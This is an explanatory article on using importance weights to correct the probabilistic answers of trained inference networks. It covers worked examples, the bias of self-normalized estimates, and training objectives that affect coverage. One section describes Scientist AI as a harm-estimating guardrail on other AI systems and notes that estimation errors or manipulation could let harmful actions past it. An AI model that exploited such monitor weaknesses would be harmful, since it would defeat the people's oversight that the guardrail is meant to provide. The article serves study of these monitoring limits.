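# Correcting a Neural Network's Probabilistic Answers with Importance Weights

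## Trained inference networks and why their answers need checking

Importance weighting estimates averages under one probability distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution relative to the second. Statisticians used the technique long before neural networks became common, and machine learning researchers now use it to correct networks' answers to probabilistic questions. The network proposes possible explanations of an observation, a separate probabilistic model scores each one, and the weights correct the network's answer where it departs from the model. The weights also give some indication of how far off the network was.

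### The inference problem

A probabilistic model assigns a joint probability to explanations and observations, such as diseases and symptoms. People usually have the observation and want to know how probable some proposition about the hidden explanation is.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It may be easy to state the probability that the grass is wet given that it rains, but the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet is harder to work out. Snow, sleet or some combination could also have wet the grass, and the question leaves out relevant facts, such as whether someone turned the sprinklers on. A correct answer has to account for all these possibilities.

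A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 20% of mornings and the sprinkler runs on 25%, independently of the weather. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone, 1 after both and 0.05 after neither. The score for each of these four explanations is its prior probability (how probable it was before anyone looked at the grass) times its likelihood (how probable wet grass is if the explanation is true).

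| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Score | Score ÷ 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.36 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.375 | 1.00 |

The score of an explanation z is called the *unnormalized target*, written g(z). Scores are proportional to the probabilities of the explanations, so the sprinkler alone is about 1.2 times as probable as rain alone. However, the scores add up to 0.375 rather than 1. Their sum is the *normalizing constant* Z, or partition function, which here is the overall probability of wet grass. Dividing each score by Z gives the posterior distribution p(z) = g(z)/Z, the probabilities of the explanations after the observation. The posterior probability of rain is the sum of the scores in the rows with rain, divided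 by Z: (0.135 + 0.050)/0.375, or about 0.49.

Four rows are easy to sum, but each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of rows. Thirty unknowns make about a billion rows, and a hundred make more than 10^30. Some exact algorithms use the structure of a model to shorten the sum, occasionally by a lot, but in the worst case the computation they need still grows exponentially. Nobody can compute Z exactly for most realistic models.

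### Answering from a trained network

The traditional way to avoid computing the sum exactly is to approximate it afresh for each question. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the most familiar method, takes a long random walk through the explanations, designed so that over time the share of steps spent at each one approaches its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that MCMC can be slow and inaccurate, particularly because it has difficulty moving between separate regions of high probability. It also starts from scratch each time. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones.

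*Amortized inference* means doing most of the computation in advance. A developer trains one neural network, the *inference network*, to take in observations or a question and output a distribution q(z) over explanations or answers. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes only one pass through the network. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, point to climate modelling, astrophysics and genomics, where analysts may have thousands or millions of such problems, too many to run MCMC separately for each one.

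Reusing a stored inference can carry its errors into new answers, a drawback that shows up in people too. Gershman and Goodman told 146 online participants about a hierarchy of military officers, each of whom defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. Participants then judged how likely particular officers were to defect. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, answers to the first predicted answers to the second, though only modestly (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation when the harder question came first. An inference network relies entirely on stored inference, so its answers are open to the same kind of error.

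### Where the error comes from

*Amortization error* is the gap between the network's answer and the exact answer of the model it approximates. Part of this error comes from limited capacity: the network must handle every possible question with a fixed number of parameters, and its output is often restricted in shape. For example, no amount of training will let a single bell curve represent two separate explanations.

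In 2018 researchers put numbers on this. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, studied a kind of image model in which one network generates pictures from hidden variables and an inference network works out the hidden variables from a picture. For any distribution q, let L[q] be the average of log g(z) − log q(z) over samples from q. Because g(z) = Z·p(z), this average equals log Z minus KL(q||p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. The whole error is therefore log Z − L[q]. Now let q* be the best distribution of the permitted shape for one particular picture. The error splits into two parts:

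log Z − L[q] = (log Z − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The bracket containing log Z is the *approximation gap*, the mismatch that remains even after fitting the distribution to that picture alone. The other bracket is the *amortization gap*, the extra mismatch from using one network for all pictures. To measure them, Cremer and colleagues fitted q* separately for each of 1,000 pictures (100 for the hardest dataset). They estimated log Z with two sampling methods that tend to underestimate it, and kept the larger value. The gaps are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One nat of mismatch means that q overstates the probability of its own samples by a factor of about 2.7 on geometric average. With the simplest output shape, an independent bell curve for each hidden variable, they got the following gaps.

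| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The harder the pictures, the more of the error came from sharing one network, which is called the amortization gap. A more flexible output shape did not eliminate this error. On the photographs, a model trained with a flexible shape had an amortization gap of 42.12 nats, compared with an approximation gap of only 1.60. A larger inference network reduced the amortization gap on the clothing pictures from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, which is still a large error.

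These figures call for some caution. Cremer and colleagues measured them on the training images, so they leave out any errors specific to unfamiliar images. They also trained the generator together with the inference network and found that the generator adapts to suit the approximation, which a model fixed in advance cannot do. The amortization gap is also narrower than amortization error as defined above, which includes the approximation gap too.

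The obvious remedy is a bigger network with a richer output. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends richer families of distributions to reduce the approximation gap and further optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap. But a bigger network isn't always better. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) reports that too little capacity widens the amortization gap, while too much can make the network overfit the training set and do worse on new inputs. Bengio and colleagues expect a larger network always to do better when a model can generate unlimited synthetic training examples, because there is then no small dataset to overfit. This seems right about overfitting, but the network matches the exact answer only at the single best solution of the training problem, and finite training will generally stop short of it.

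That shortfall is insufficient training, which can cause two kinds of error. The network may give almost no probability to an entire region of good explanations because that region never came up in training. Or it may learn roughly where the region is but get the details wrong, such as where the probability peaks. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation reduces it, without new observations of the world.

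Inputs unlike the training data are another source of error. Shreshtth and colleagues describe amortized inference as accurate when the training conditions represent the conditions of use, and less accurate and less stable once the process that generates the data drifts from the training conditions. If an input is merely rare under the model, the model's exact posterior is still correct, but the network approximates it poorly. If the model itself is wrong about the world, the exact posterior is wrong too. Importance weights can help only with the network's error, because they compare the network with the model.

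### Early attempts to correct the answers

Researchers were combining fast learned guesses with a slower correction before neural networks became the usual tool. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman started with Bayesian networks, which represent variables as nodes and draw arrows to each one from its direct causes. They rearranged the arrows so that the observations came first and the causes followed, then estimated the reversed probabilities from samples. The reversed networks produce explanations quickly, but the paper describes them as "fast, but possibly biased recognition models", so each explanation is used only as a suggestion. A standard MCMC rule, Metropolis–Hastings, then accepts or rejects the suggestion by comparing how probable it and the current explanation are under the original model, adjusting for how likely the learned inverse is to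 propose each.

With this arrangement, a poor inverse slows the sampler more than it harms the correctness of its answers. On a network of 120 yes-or-no variables, 15 of them observed, suggestions that changed up to 20 variables at once did worse than ordinary MCMC when the inverses had little training, because the rule rejected most of them. With more training, the suggestions sped the sampler up. Stuhlmüller and colleagues also ran a small test, on 12 variables, of how capacity trades off against training. With few training samples, a logistic regression (a simple statistical predictor which, in general, cannot represent the exact posterior) gave better results than a plain table of observed frequencies. The table, which converges on the right answer, overtook it once there were enough samples.

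Two years later Paige and Wood, in *Inference Networks for Graphical Models*, replaced the frequency tables with a neural network, trained in advance entirely on data simulated from the model. A user could take the network's output directly, as a "crude approximate estimator", or refine it by importance sampling, which weights each sample by the model's score divided by the network's own probability for it. In a curve-fitting example, the network's curves came close to the true posterior but were slightly more spread out, an error that reweighting handles well. Paige and Wood also tried the approach on real failure records of power plant pumps and reported estimates close to the true posterior. The paper was short and presented these as representative examples, without testing the approach systematically. *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models* (Paige and Wood,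 2016) developed the version in which the network guides sequential Monte Carlo, which does the weighting in stages.

### Why AI safety researchers are interested

Some people in AI safety are interested in the subject because of Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio and colleagues. It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another, the "inference machine", would be an inference network in the sense above, and would answer questions by averaging over those theories in proportion to their posterior probability. One intended use is as a guardrail on other AI systems. The inference machine would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. If an amortization error made the estimate too low, the guardrail could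 let a harmful action through. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network's immediate answers can be incoherent and open to manipulation, and they propose doing extra computation when a question is asked. They also note that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, so it is not yet known how the methods behave at the scale of the largest AI systems.

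### Scoring one explanation and summing over all of them

Any such correction needs something more reliable than the network to compare it with. The exact answer is out of reach, but the model's score for a single explanation can be computed. Each score in the wet-grass table took a few multiplications. With a hundred yes-or-no unknowns, a score takes perhaps a hundred multiplications, while computing Z requires adding more than 10^30 scores. Bengio and colleagues compare training under these conditions to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can measure the height of any spot they visit and use the mountains already found to guess where others may be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They also mention Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but which no computer can play perfectly.

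The score g(z) is easy to compute only when the explanation z is complete. If z leaves out relevant variables, the likelihood contains its own sum over them, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to be normal for large theories about the world. They suggest approximating that sum with the inference network itself, but then the score includes some of the network's error and is no longer an independent check. When explanations are complete, anyone can sample z from the network, compute g(z) exactly, and compare it with the probability q(z) that the network gave it, without knowing Z.

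## How reweighting turns the network's samples into a corrected answer

The *importance weight* of an explanation z drawn from the network is the ratio of the model's score to the network's probability, w(z) = g(z)/q(z). An unusually large weight means that the network draws z too rarely for its score, and an unusually small one means that it draws z too often. Counting each draw in proportion to its weight corrects for both. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure roughly as follows in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*.

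1. Draw n explanations z₁, …, zₙ independently from q.
2. Compute the score g(zᵢ) of each draw.
3. Divide it by the network's probability to get the weight w(zᵢ) = g(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ).
4. Average the weights to estimate the normalizing constant: Ẑ = (1/n) Σ w(zᵢ).
5. To estimate the probability of a proposition A, add up the weights of the draws under which A holds and divide by the sum of all the weights.

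In symbols, let f(z) be 1 if A holds under z and 0 if it does not. The corrected answer is then the *self-normalized estimate*:

P̂(A) = Σ w(zᵢ) f(zᵢ) / Σ w(zᵢ)

The function f can also give a number that depends on the explanation, such as the mass of a star. The formula then estimates the posterior average of that number.

### An example with four explanations

Suppose there are only four possible explanations, with the invented scores below, and that proposition A holds under explanations 1 and 3.

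| Explanation | A holds? | Score g | Posterior p | Network q | Weight w = g/q | Draws out of 10 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | No | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | | 10 | 5.0 |

The network's own answer for A is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, but the true answer is (0.30 + 0.08)/0.50 = 0.76. The network greatly underestimates A, mainly because it assigns equal probability to explanations 1 and 2 when the first is three times as probable as the second.

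If ten draws come out in the expected proportions, their weights sum to 5.0, and the mean weight is 0.50, the correct value of Z. The draws in which A holds have a total weight of 3.8, so the estimated probability of A is 3.8/5.0 = 0.76, which is also correct. This works because the network draws each explanation in proportion to q, and each draw is weighted by g/q. The q cancels, so each explanation's total weight is proportional to g.

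The weights don't depend on A, so the same ten draws can answer other questions about the hidden variables. For a proposition that holds under explanations 1 and 2, the corrected answer is 4.0/5.0 = 0.80. The network's uncorrected answer is also 0.80, so a network can be right about one proposition even when it is wrong about another.

Ten draws are too few for a precise answer. They have only about a 4% chance of coming out in exactly these proportions. If the counts are 5, 3, 2 and 0, Ẑ is 0.61 and the corrected answer is 0.88. If they are 3, 5, 0 and 2, Ẑ is 0.39 and the corrected answer is 0.58. The raw share of draws under which A holds is closer to the truth than the corrected answer in the first case (0.70), but much further from it in the second (0.30).

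With four explanations, it would be easier to add up all the scores. But the procedure computes g only for explanations the network has drawn, so it works the same way when there are 10^30 possible explanations.

### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. A single draw lands on explanation z with probability q(z) and then contributes a weight of g(z)/q(z). Its average contribution is therefore

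Σ q(z) · g(z)/q(z) = Σ g(z) = Z

where the sums run over all explanations (integrals replace them if the hidden variables are continuous). In the example this is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.50. Averaging n draws leaves the mean unchanged, so Ẑ is unbiased for any n, even n = 1. More draws only reduce the scatter, which in the example has a standard deviation of 0.26/√n, or about 0.08 with ten draws.

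In practice, programs work with logarithms because the scores can be extremely small. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) reweighted the output of DINGO, a network that infers the properties of merging black holes from detector data. For one event, their estimate of log Z was about −15,832, which makes Z roughly 10^−6876, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary floating-point numbers can represent, around 10^−308.

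Although Ẑ is unbiased, its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm is steeper at low values, so an underestimate of Z lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Dax and colleagues show that the size of this bias is approximately Var(w)/(2Z²n), which is about 0.014 in the example with ten draws. The bias shrinks faster than the random error as n grows, and they found it negligible in their own analyses.

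### Why the corrected answer is only consistent

The corrected answer has a weaker guarantee. It is *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true answer as the number of draws, n, grows, but it is slightly biased when n is finite.

*Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) proves convergence by treating the top and bottom of the fraction separately. Dividing both by n makes each an average. By the law of large numbers, the top converges to Σ q(z) w(z) f(z) = Σ g(z) f(z), the total score of the explanations under which A holds, and the bottom converges to Z. In the example, they converge to 0.38 and 0.50, so the ratio converges to 0.76. Any unknown constant factor in g appears in both and cancels, so the estimate doesn't require knowing Z.

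Both averages are unbiased, but the ratio of two unbiased estimates generally isn't. With a single draw, for example, the draw's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the corrected answer is 1 if A holds under that draw and 0 otherwise. On average this gives 0.50, the network's uncorrected answer. With two draws, working through all the possible pairs gives an average of 0.63, and with ten draws the average is about 0.74.

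The reason the example errs on the low side is that the explanations supporting A have the larger weights. When a sample happens to contain many of them, the sum on the bottom is also large, which dampens the overestimate. When it contains few, the sum is small, which damps the underestimate less. Deligiannidis and colleagues prove a general formula for the bias when n is large, under mild conditions on the weights:

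bias ≈ −(1/n) Σ q(z) (w(z)/Z)² (f(z) − P(A))

In the example, the bias is about −0.19/n and the standard deviation of the answer is about 0.37/√n, so the bias shrinks faster as the number of draws n grows. With ten draws, the bias is about −0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. With 1,000 draws, they are about −0.0002 and 0.012.

If Z were known, averaging w(zᵢ)f(zᵢ) and dividing by Z would give an unbiased estimate, though not necessarily a better one. In the example, a single draw of explanation 1 would give an estimated probability of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, which is impossible. With n samples, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.76/√n, twice that of the self-normalized one. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead keeps the answer between 0 and 1 and, in this example, removes a lot of noise while adding a little bias.

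### When the bias matters

*BR-SNIS* (2022) warns that the bias of self-normalized estimates can be significant in some applications. For example, suppose someone corrects the answers to 10,000 questions like the one above, using ten draws for each, and averages the results. The random errors mostly cancel, leaving a random error of about 0.001, but the bias remains and makes the average about 0.02 too low.

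This increases the computation such averages need. According to Deligiannidis and colleagues, if computation C is divided in the best way between the number of questions and the number of draws per question, the mean squared error falls in proportion to C^(−2/3), rather than C^(−1) as it would with unbiased answers. Reducing the typical error tenfold then takes about 1,000 times as much computation instead of 100 times. They also discuss training methods that use self-normalized estimates to adjust a network, which can carry the bias over into the trained network.

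*Independent Metropolis–Hastings* uses the same weights in a way that reduces the bias. It keeps one current explanation, draws a new one from the network, and switches to it with probability min(1, w_new/w_current). Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that, in fairly general conditions, the explanation this process ends on after n steps follows the posterior more closely than one picked from n draws in proportion to their weights. They also show how to combine pairs of such processes into an unbiased estimate. For a single question with plenty of draws, however, plain reweighting is a good choice because its long-run random error is never larger than that of independent Metropolis–Hastings.

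### What the method requires

The procedure requires drawing samples from q and computing q(z) and g(z) for each sample. It also requires q to be positive wherever p is.

Many networks are designed to meet the requirements on sampling and computing q. Some choose the hidden variables one at a time and output a probability for each choice, so q(z) is the product of those probabilities. A *normalizing flow*, the design used in DINGO, passes random noise through a series of reversible transformations. The density of the result is the density of the noise, adjusted for how much the transformations stretch or compress the space around it.

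Because the model can easily score only complete explanations, the network has to sample every variable that the score depends on, even those nobody is interested in. For networks of causes and effects, Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017) state in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* that the sampled variables must include those directly connected to the observations and all the causes behind them. In gravitational-wave analysis, the likelihood depends on the phase of the wave at a reference frequency, which is of little physical interest and which DINGO had trouble learning. Dax and colleagues therefore let the network sample the other 14 parameters and added the phase afterwards. For each sample, they evaluated the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 phases, drew one in proportion to its probability, and multiplied q by that phase's probability density. *Rapid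 Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the same technique to extend a 20-parameter proposal to 21 parameters.

The proof cancels q(z), so q must be positive wherever p is, a condition known as coverage. If q(z) is zero for some explanation, its term is missing from the sum however many samples are drawn. But coverage only guarantees that the answer converges eventually. Suppose that the posterior is a bell curve and the network outputs a narrower bell curve with the same centre. Then q is positive everywhere, but the weights grow without limit towards the tails. A condition given by Deligiannidis and colleagues implies that the weights have infinite variance when the network's variance is at most half the true variance. The usual rule that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n then no longer applies. A network that is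 somewhat too broad is safer, because its weights have an upper limit.

### Networks that output only a probability

Reweighting can't correct the answer of a network that skips the explanations and outputs only a single number, such as a probability of 0.50 for A. One could draw "yes" or "no" with that probability, but weighting a "yes" requires its score, the sum of g over all the explanations under which A holds. In the four-explanation example, that sum is 0.38 for "yes" and 0.12 for "no". In a realistic model, these sums are as hard to compute as Z. Anyone who could compute them could get the exact answer, 0.38/(0.38 + 0.12) in the example, without the network.

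The method therefore needs a network that also samples the hidden variables. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose using extra computation at question time to generate summary explanations that would refine the answer. These explanations could be weighted if they are complete enough for the model to score.

A list of separate probabilities, one for each hidden variable, isn't enough either if the network samples each variable independently. Douglas and colleagues built a network with this kind of output for medical diagnosis and described a simple example of the problem. Suppose that one condition always causes another, that nothing else causes the second, and that each has a posterior probability of 0.001. The two are then always present or absent together, so the true probability of having both is one in a thousand. Even if the network gives each condition exactly the right probability,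 independent sampling ignores the link between them and produces both together only once in a million draws. That draw has a weight of 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000, while draws in which both are absent have weights of about 1. A run of 1,000 draws will almost always miss the pair and put its probability at 0. In the rare run that includes it once, the corrected probability jumps to about 0.5.

Douglas and colleagues restore the connection by sampling the variables in sequence. They draw the first variable from the network's probability for it, feed the result back in as an observation, and run the network again to get the probability of the next variable given everything so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the sampled values gives q(z) for the full explanation. In the example, the network would receive the sampled value of the first condition before the second was sampled, and the extreme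 weight would disappear if the network's conditional probabilities were accurate. The drawback is that each explanation takes one pass through the network per variable. Douglas and colleagues also tried a faster compromise that runs the network once and mixes its separate probabilities with the model's rules for how causes produce effects.

### Generators without a cheap density

Some networks produce good samples but offer no efficient way to compute q(z). The best-known are diffusion samplers, which start from random noise and move towards an explanation in many small steps, adding fresh noise along the way. Countless paths can end at the same explanation, and q(z) is the sum of their probabilities. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such densities generally intractable to compute. Samplers based on controlled stochastic differential equations, in which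 a network steers a randomly moving point towards the target, have the same problem.

One solution is to weight the whole path. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) gives the formula for a path x₀, x₁, …, x_T that ends at the explanation x_T:

w(path) = g(x_T) · B(x_{T−1}|x_T) ··· B(x₀|x₁) / [π₀(x₀) · F(x₁|x₀) ··· F(x_T|x_{T−1})]

The denominator is the probability that the sampler takes this path. π₀ is the distribution of the starting noise, and F gives the probability of each step. In the numerator, B gives the probability of each step back from the explanation to the noise. For each endpoint, the probabilities of all the backward walks sum to 1, so summing the numerator over all paths gives Z, and the earlier proof of unbiasedness still works. The disadvantage is that path weights vary at least as much as g(z)/q(z) would, because two paths to the same explanation can have different weights.

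Some versions treat the path as continuous and approximate it with short time steps. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) notes that this approximation introduces its own bias. Shorter steps reduce this bias, but more draws don't remove it. Using the probabilities of the actual steps, as in the formula above, avoids it.

Another option is to replace the random path with a deterministic one. *Bridge Matching Sampler* (2026) describes a smooth flow that has the same distribution as the random process at every moment, and whose density a program can track from start to finish. But in *FALCON*, Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) say that computing an accurate density for flows of this kind takes thousands of network evaluations per sample. They sample the possible shapes of molecules, where g depends on a molecule's energy. Newer flows that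 take only a few large steps are much faster, but the density formula requires reversible steps, which these flows don't guarantee. Rehman and colleagues added a penalty during training for steps that the network can't undo. They report matching the slower flows about a hundred times faster. Training makes the steps only approximately reversible, though, so the computed density may be slightly wrong.

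The group-equivariant variant of DINGO lacks a density for a different reason. To exploit a symmetry of the problem, it alternates between sampling the black holes' parameters and sampling slightly blurred versions of the times at which the signal reached each detector. It usually takes about 30 rounds to settle, but some events need up to 500. The final samples have no formula for their density, so Dax and colleagues generated 400,000 of them and trained a small normalizing flow on the blurred arrival times, one for each of two detectors. They then drew new arrival times from this flow and used the original network to draw the parameters given those times. The product of the two densities is q, and the score gains a factor for how probable the blurred times are given the parameters. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) reports that, with this extra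 step, the older system takes roughly an hour to produce 100,000 reweighted samples, compared with five to ten minutes for a newer network that has a usable density from the start.

The usual remedy is to fit a second density model to the samples, but the reliability of the answer depends on which model the weighted samples come from. Dax and colleagues drew theirs from the fitted model. Errors in the fit make the proposal worse, but the weights still use the true density of the samples, so the answer converges on the right value as long as the fitted model covers the posterior. *BoltzNCE* (Aggarwal, Boffi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the samples from the original generator and uses the fitted density only as the denominator of the weights. This is faster, and it gave results comparable to those from exact densities on one small molecule, alanine dipeptide, but the guarantee of convergence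 now depends on the accuracy of the fit.

The four-explanation example illustrates the possible error. Suppose the network still draws explanations with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, but the fitted model assigns them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights become 0.60, 0.33, 0.80 and 0.20, and with more draws the corrected answer converges to 0.68 instead of 0.76. Drawing from the fitted model, with the same weights, would make it converge to 0.76.

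## Training a network whose samples can be reweighted

Reweighting can correct a network's answer only in the regions where the network draws samples, and those regions depend heavily on how it was trained. The two common training objectives are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior p and the network's distribution q. Both reach their minimum of zero only when q equals p, but an imperfect network makes different errors under each objective, and reweighting corrects one kind much better than the other.

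### Training on simulated pairs

Let x be the observation, so that the exact posterior is p(z|x) and the network outputs q(z|x). The *forward* divergence averages the mismatch over the true posterior:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(z|x) log [p(z|x) / q(z|x)]

This looks impossible to use, because nobody can compute p(z|x). But a developer usually wants a network that works for many observations, and can average the divergence over observations simulated from the model. Drawing an explanation from the prior and then simulating an observation gives pairs with the same joint distribution as drawing an observation first and then an explanation from its posterior. The average is therefore

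average KL(p||q) = constant − average of log q(z|x) over simulated pairs (z, x)

where the constant doesn't depend on the network. Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019), in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, train networks with this objective, which they take from Paige and Wood. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw an explanation z from the prior.
2. Simulate an observation x that z could produce.
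3. Give x to the network and compute q(z|x), the probability it assigns to the explanation that actually produced x.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to increase log q(z|x).

Training doesn't require Z, or even the score g. In the wet-grass example, about 375 of every 1,000 simulated mornings have wet grass. Of these, 135 had only rain, 160 had only the sprinkler, 50 had both and 30 had neither. The network's only input is the wet grass, so it has to give the same probabilities on all 375 mornings. Its loss is lowest when those probabilities match the four cases' shares of the 375 mornings, 0.36, 0.43, 0.13 and 0.08, which are the posterior probabilities.

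Suppose the network gave "neither" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.08. Its loss on each of those 30 mornings would rise from 2.5 to 9.2 nats, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. Putting probability on a bad explanation raises the loss much less, because it only takes probability away from the good ones. Networks trained this way therefore tend to spread their probability over all of p and beyond it, which is the safer error for reweighting.

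### Training from the score alone

The *reverse* divergence, KL(q||p), averages over the network's own samples instead. It equals log Z − L[q], the error that Cremer and colleagues measured, where L[q] is the average of log g(z) − log q(z). Since log Z is fixed, increasing L[q] reduces the divergence. A developer can do this by drawing explanations from the network, scoring them and adjusting the network, which is the usual form of variational inference. This needs only g, but a region that the network never samples contributes nothing to the average.

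For example, suppose the posterior consists of two equal bell curves with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4, and the network can output only one bell curve. It could match the right-hand peak exactly, or cover both peaks with a curve of mean 0 and variance 17, the mean and variance of the whole posterior. The divergences, in nats, are as follows.

| Network's output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
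| Right-hand peak only | 15.3 | 0.69 |
| Broad curve over both peaks | 0.72 | 2.10 |

Forward training favors the broad curve, while reverse training favors the single peak. Reweighting works well on the broad curve, where 100 draws are about as informative as 42 draws from the exact posterior. It can't fix the single peak, because practically every draw gets the same weight, equal to half the true Z. The correction therefore changes nothing, and the problem can't be detected from the weights.

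A more flexible output doesn't necessarily solve this. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures* (2020) gives the network several bell curves to combine, but expects ordinary reverse training to collapse them and neglect other modes. Its remedy is to average several weights before taking the logarithm, so that the objective becomes the average of

log [(w(z₁) + … + w(z_T)) / T]

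A few draws with tiny weights then do little harm, so a broad proposal is penalized less. In the two-peak example with T = 10, this objective is about 0.08 nats below log Z for the broad curve and 0.69 below for the single peak, so the broad curve now scores higher. However, a network that starts on one peak may still never draw a sample from the other, in which case it has no samples from which to learn about that peak.

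*Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) pairs this objective with proposals that have heavier tails than a bell curve. The gains in accuracy were small and shrank in higher dimensions, but training became faster and more reliable.

The same difficulty affects Scientist AI, whose theory generator Bengio and colleagues plan to train from an unnormalized target. The training methods they favour can use theories from any source, not just the network's own samples, but they concede that the network may still miss modes that training never visits. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it at least doesn't miss any of those. The inference machine would then train partly on data simulated from the generated theories, and this forward training couldn't restore a theory that the generator had missed.

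### When the tails are too light

A network can find every mode and still be a poor proposal because its tails are too light. Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, warn that the variance of the weights may be large or infinite if q is much smaller than p anywhere. For two bell curves, a short calculation shows that the weights' variance becomes infinite once the proposal's variance falls to half the target's, the limit given earlier.

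Let the target be N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proposal be N(0, s²). Scaling the weights so that they average 1 gives

p(z)/q(z) = s · exp[(z²/2)(1/s² − 1)]

The variance depends on the average squared weight under q, which is

∫ p(z)²/q(z) dz = (s/√(2π)) ∫ exp[−z²(1 − 1/(2s²))] dz

The integral is finite only if 1 − 1/(2s²) is positive, which means s² > 1/2. In that case, the average squared weight is s²/√(2s² − 1).

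| Proposal variance s² | Forward KL (nats) | Average squared weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | infinite | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.34 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.29 | 3.16 |

The proposals with variances 0.5 and 2.5 have almost the same forward divergence, yet the first has infinite weight variance and the second works very well. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the proposal's tails are heavy enough.

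When the weights have infinite variance, rare draws have too much influence on the estimate. With s² = 0.5, the proposal produces a value beyond ±3 about once in 45,000 draws, although such values make up 0.27% of the target. Most samples of a few thousand draws contain none, so they underestimate the tails. When one appears, its weight is at least 60 times the average.

### Does forward training guarantee coverage?

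Dax and colleagues trained DINGO with *neural posterior estimation*, which uses simulated pairs. They expect such a network always to cover the entire posterior, because the forward divergence is infinite unless q is positive wherever p is. In their conclusion, they call this a guarantee that the network won't miss secondary modes. The guarantee holds for a network that exactly minimizes the ideal loss, but not necessarily for one trained for a finite time.

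The condition that q be positive is easy to meet. A normalizing flow that starts from Gaussian noise has positive density at every point even before training, so missing a mode adds only a finite amount to the forward divergence, and that amount can be small. For example, if a mode holds 1% of the posterior and the network assigns it a probability of one in a million, the forward divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

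Training also averages the loss over all simulated observations. Goliński and colleagues point out that the choice of distribution over observations is somewhat arbitrary and determines which ones the network handles best. Suppose only one observation in 10,000 has the 1% mode just described. One simulated pair in a million then comes from that mode, and a training run of a million pairs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Missing the mode adds less than 0.00001 nats to the average loss, too little for a developer to notice.

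The training loss also does not constrain the network on observations unlike the simulated ones, and Dax and colleagues expect DINGO to struggle on them. They report that its tails are occasionally too light, which leads to underestimates of Z when n is small.

Optimization can also fail. When Goliński and colleagues simulated new pairs for every training step, their networks often got stuck sampling from the prior. This does little harm to coverage, since the prior covers the posterior, but it makes the proposal very inefficient. Following Paige and Wood, they instead reused a fixed set of pairs until the loss on separate validation pairs began to rise, then simulated a new set.

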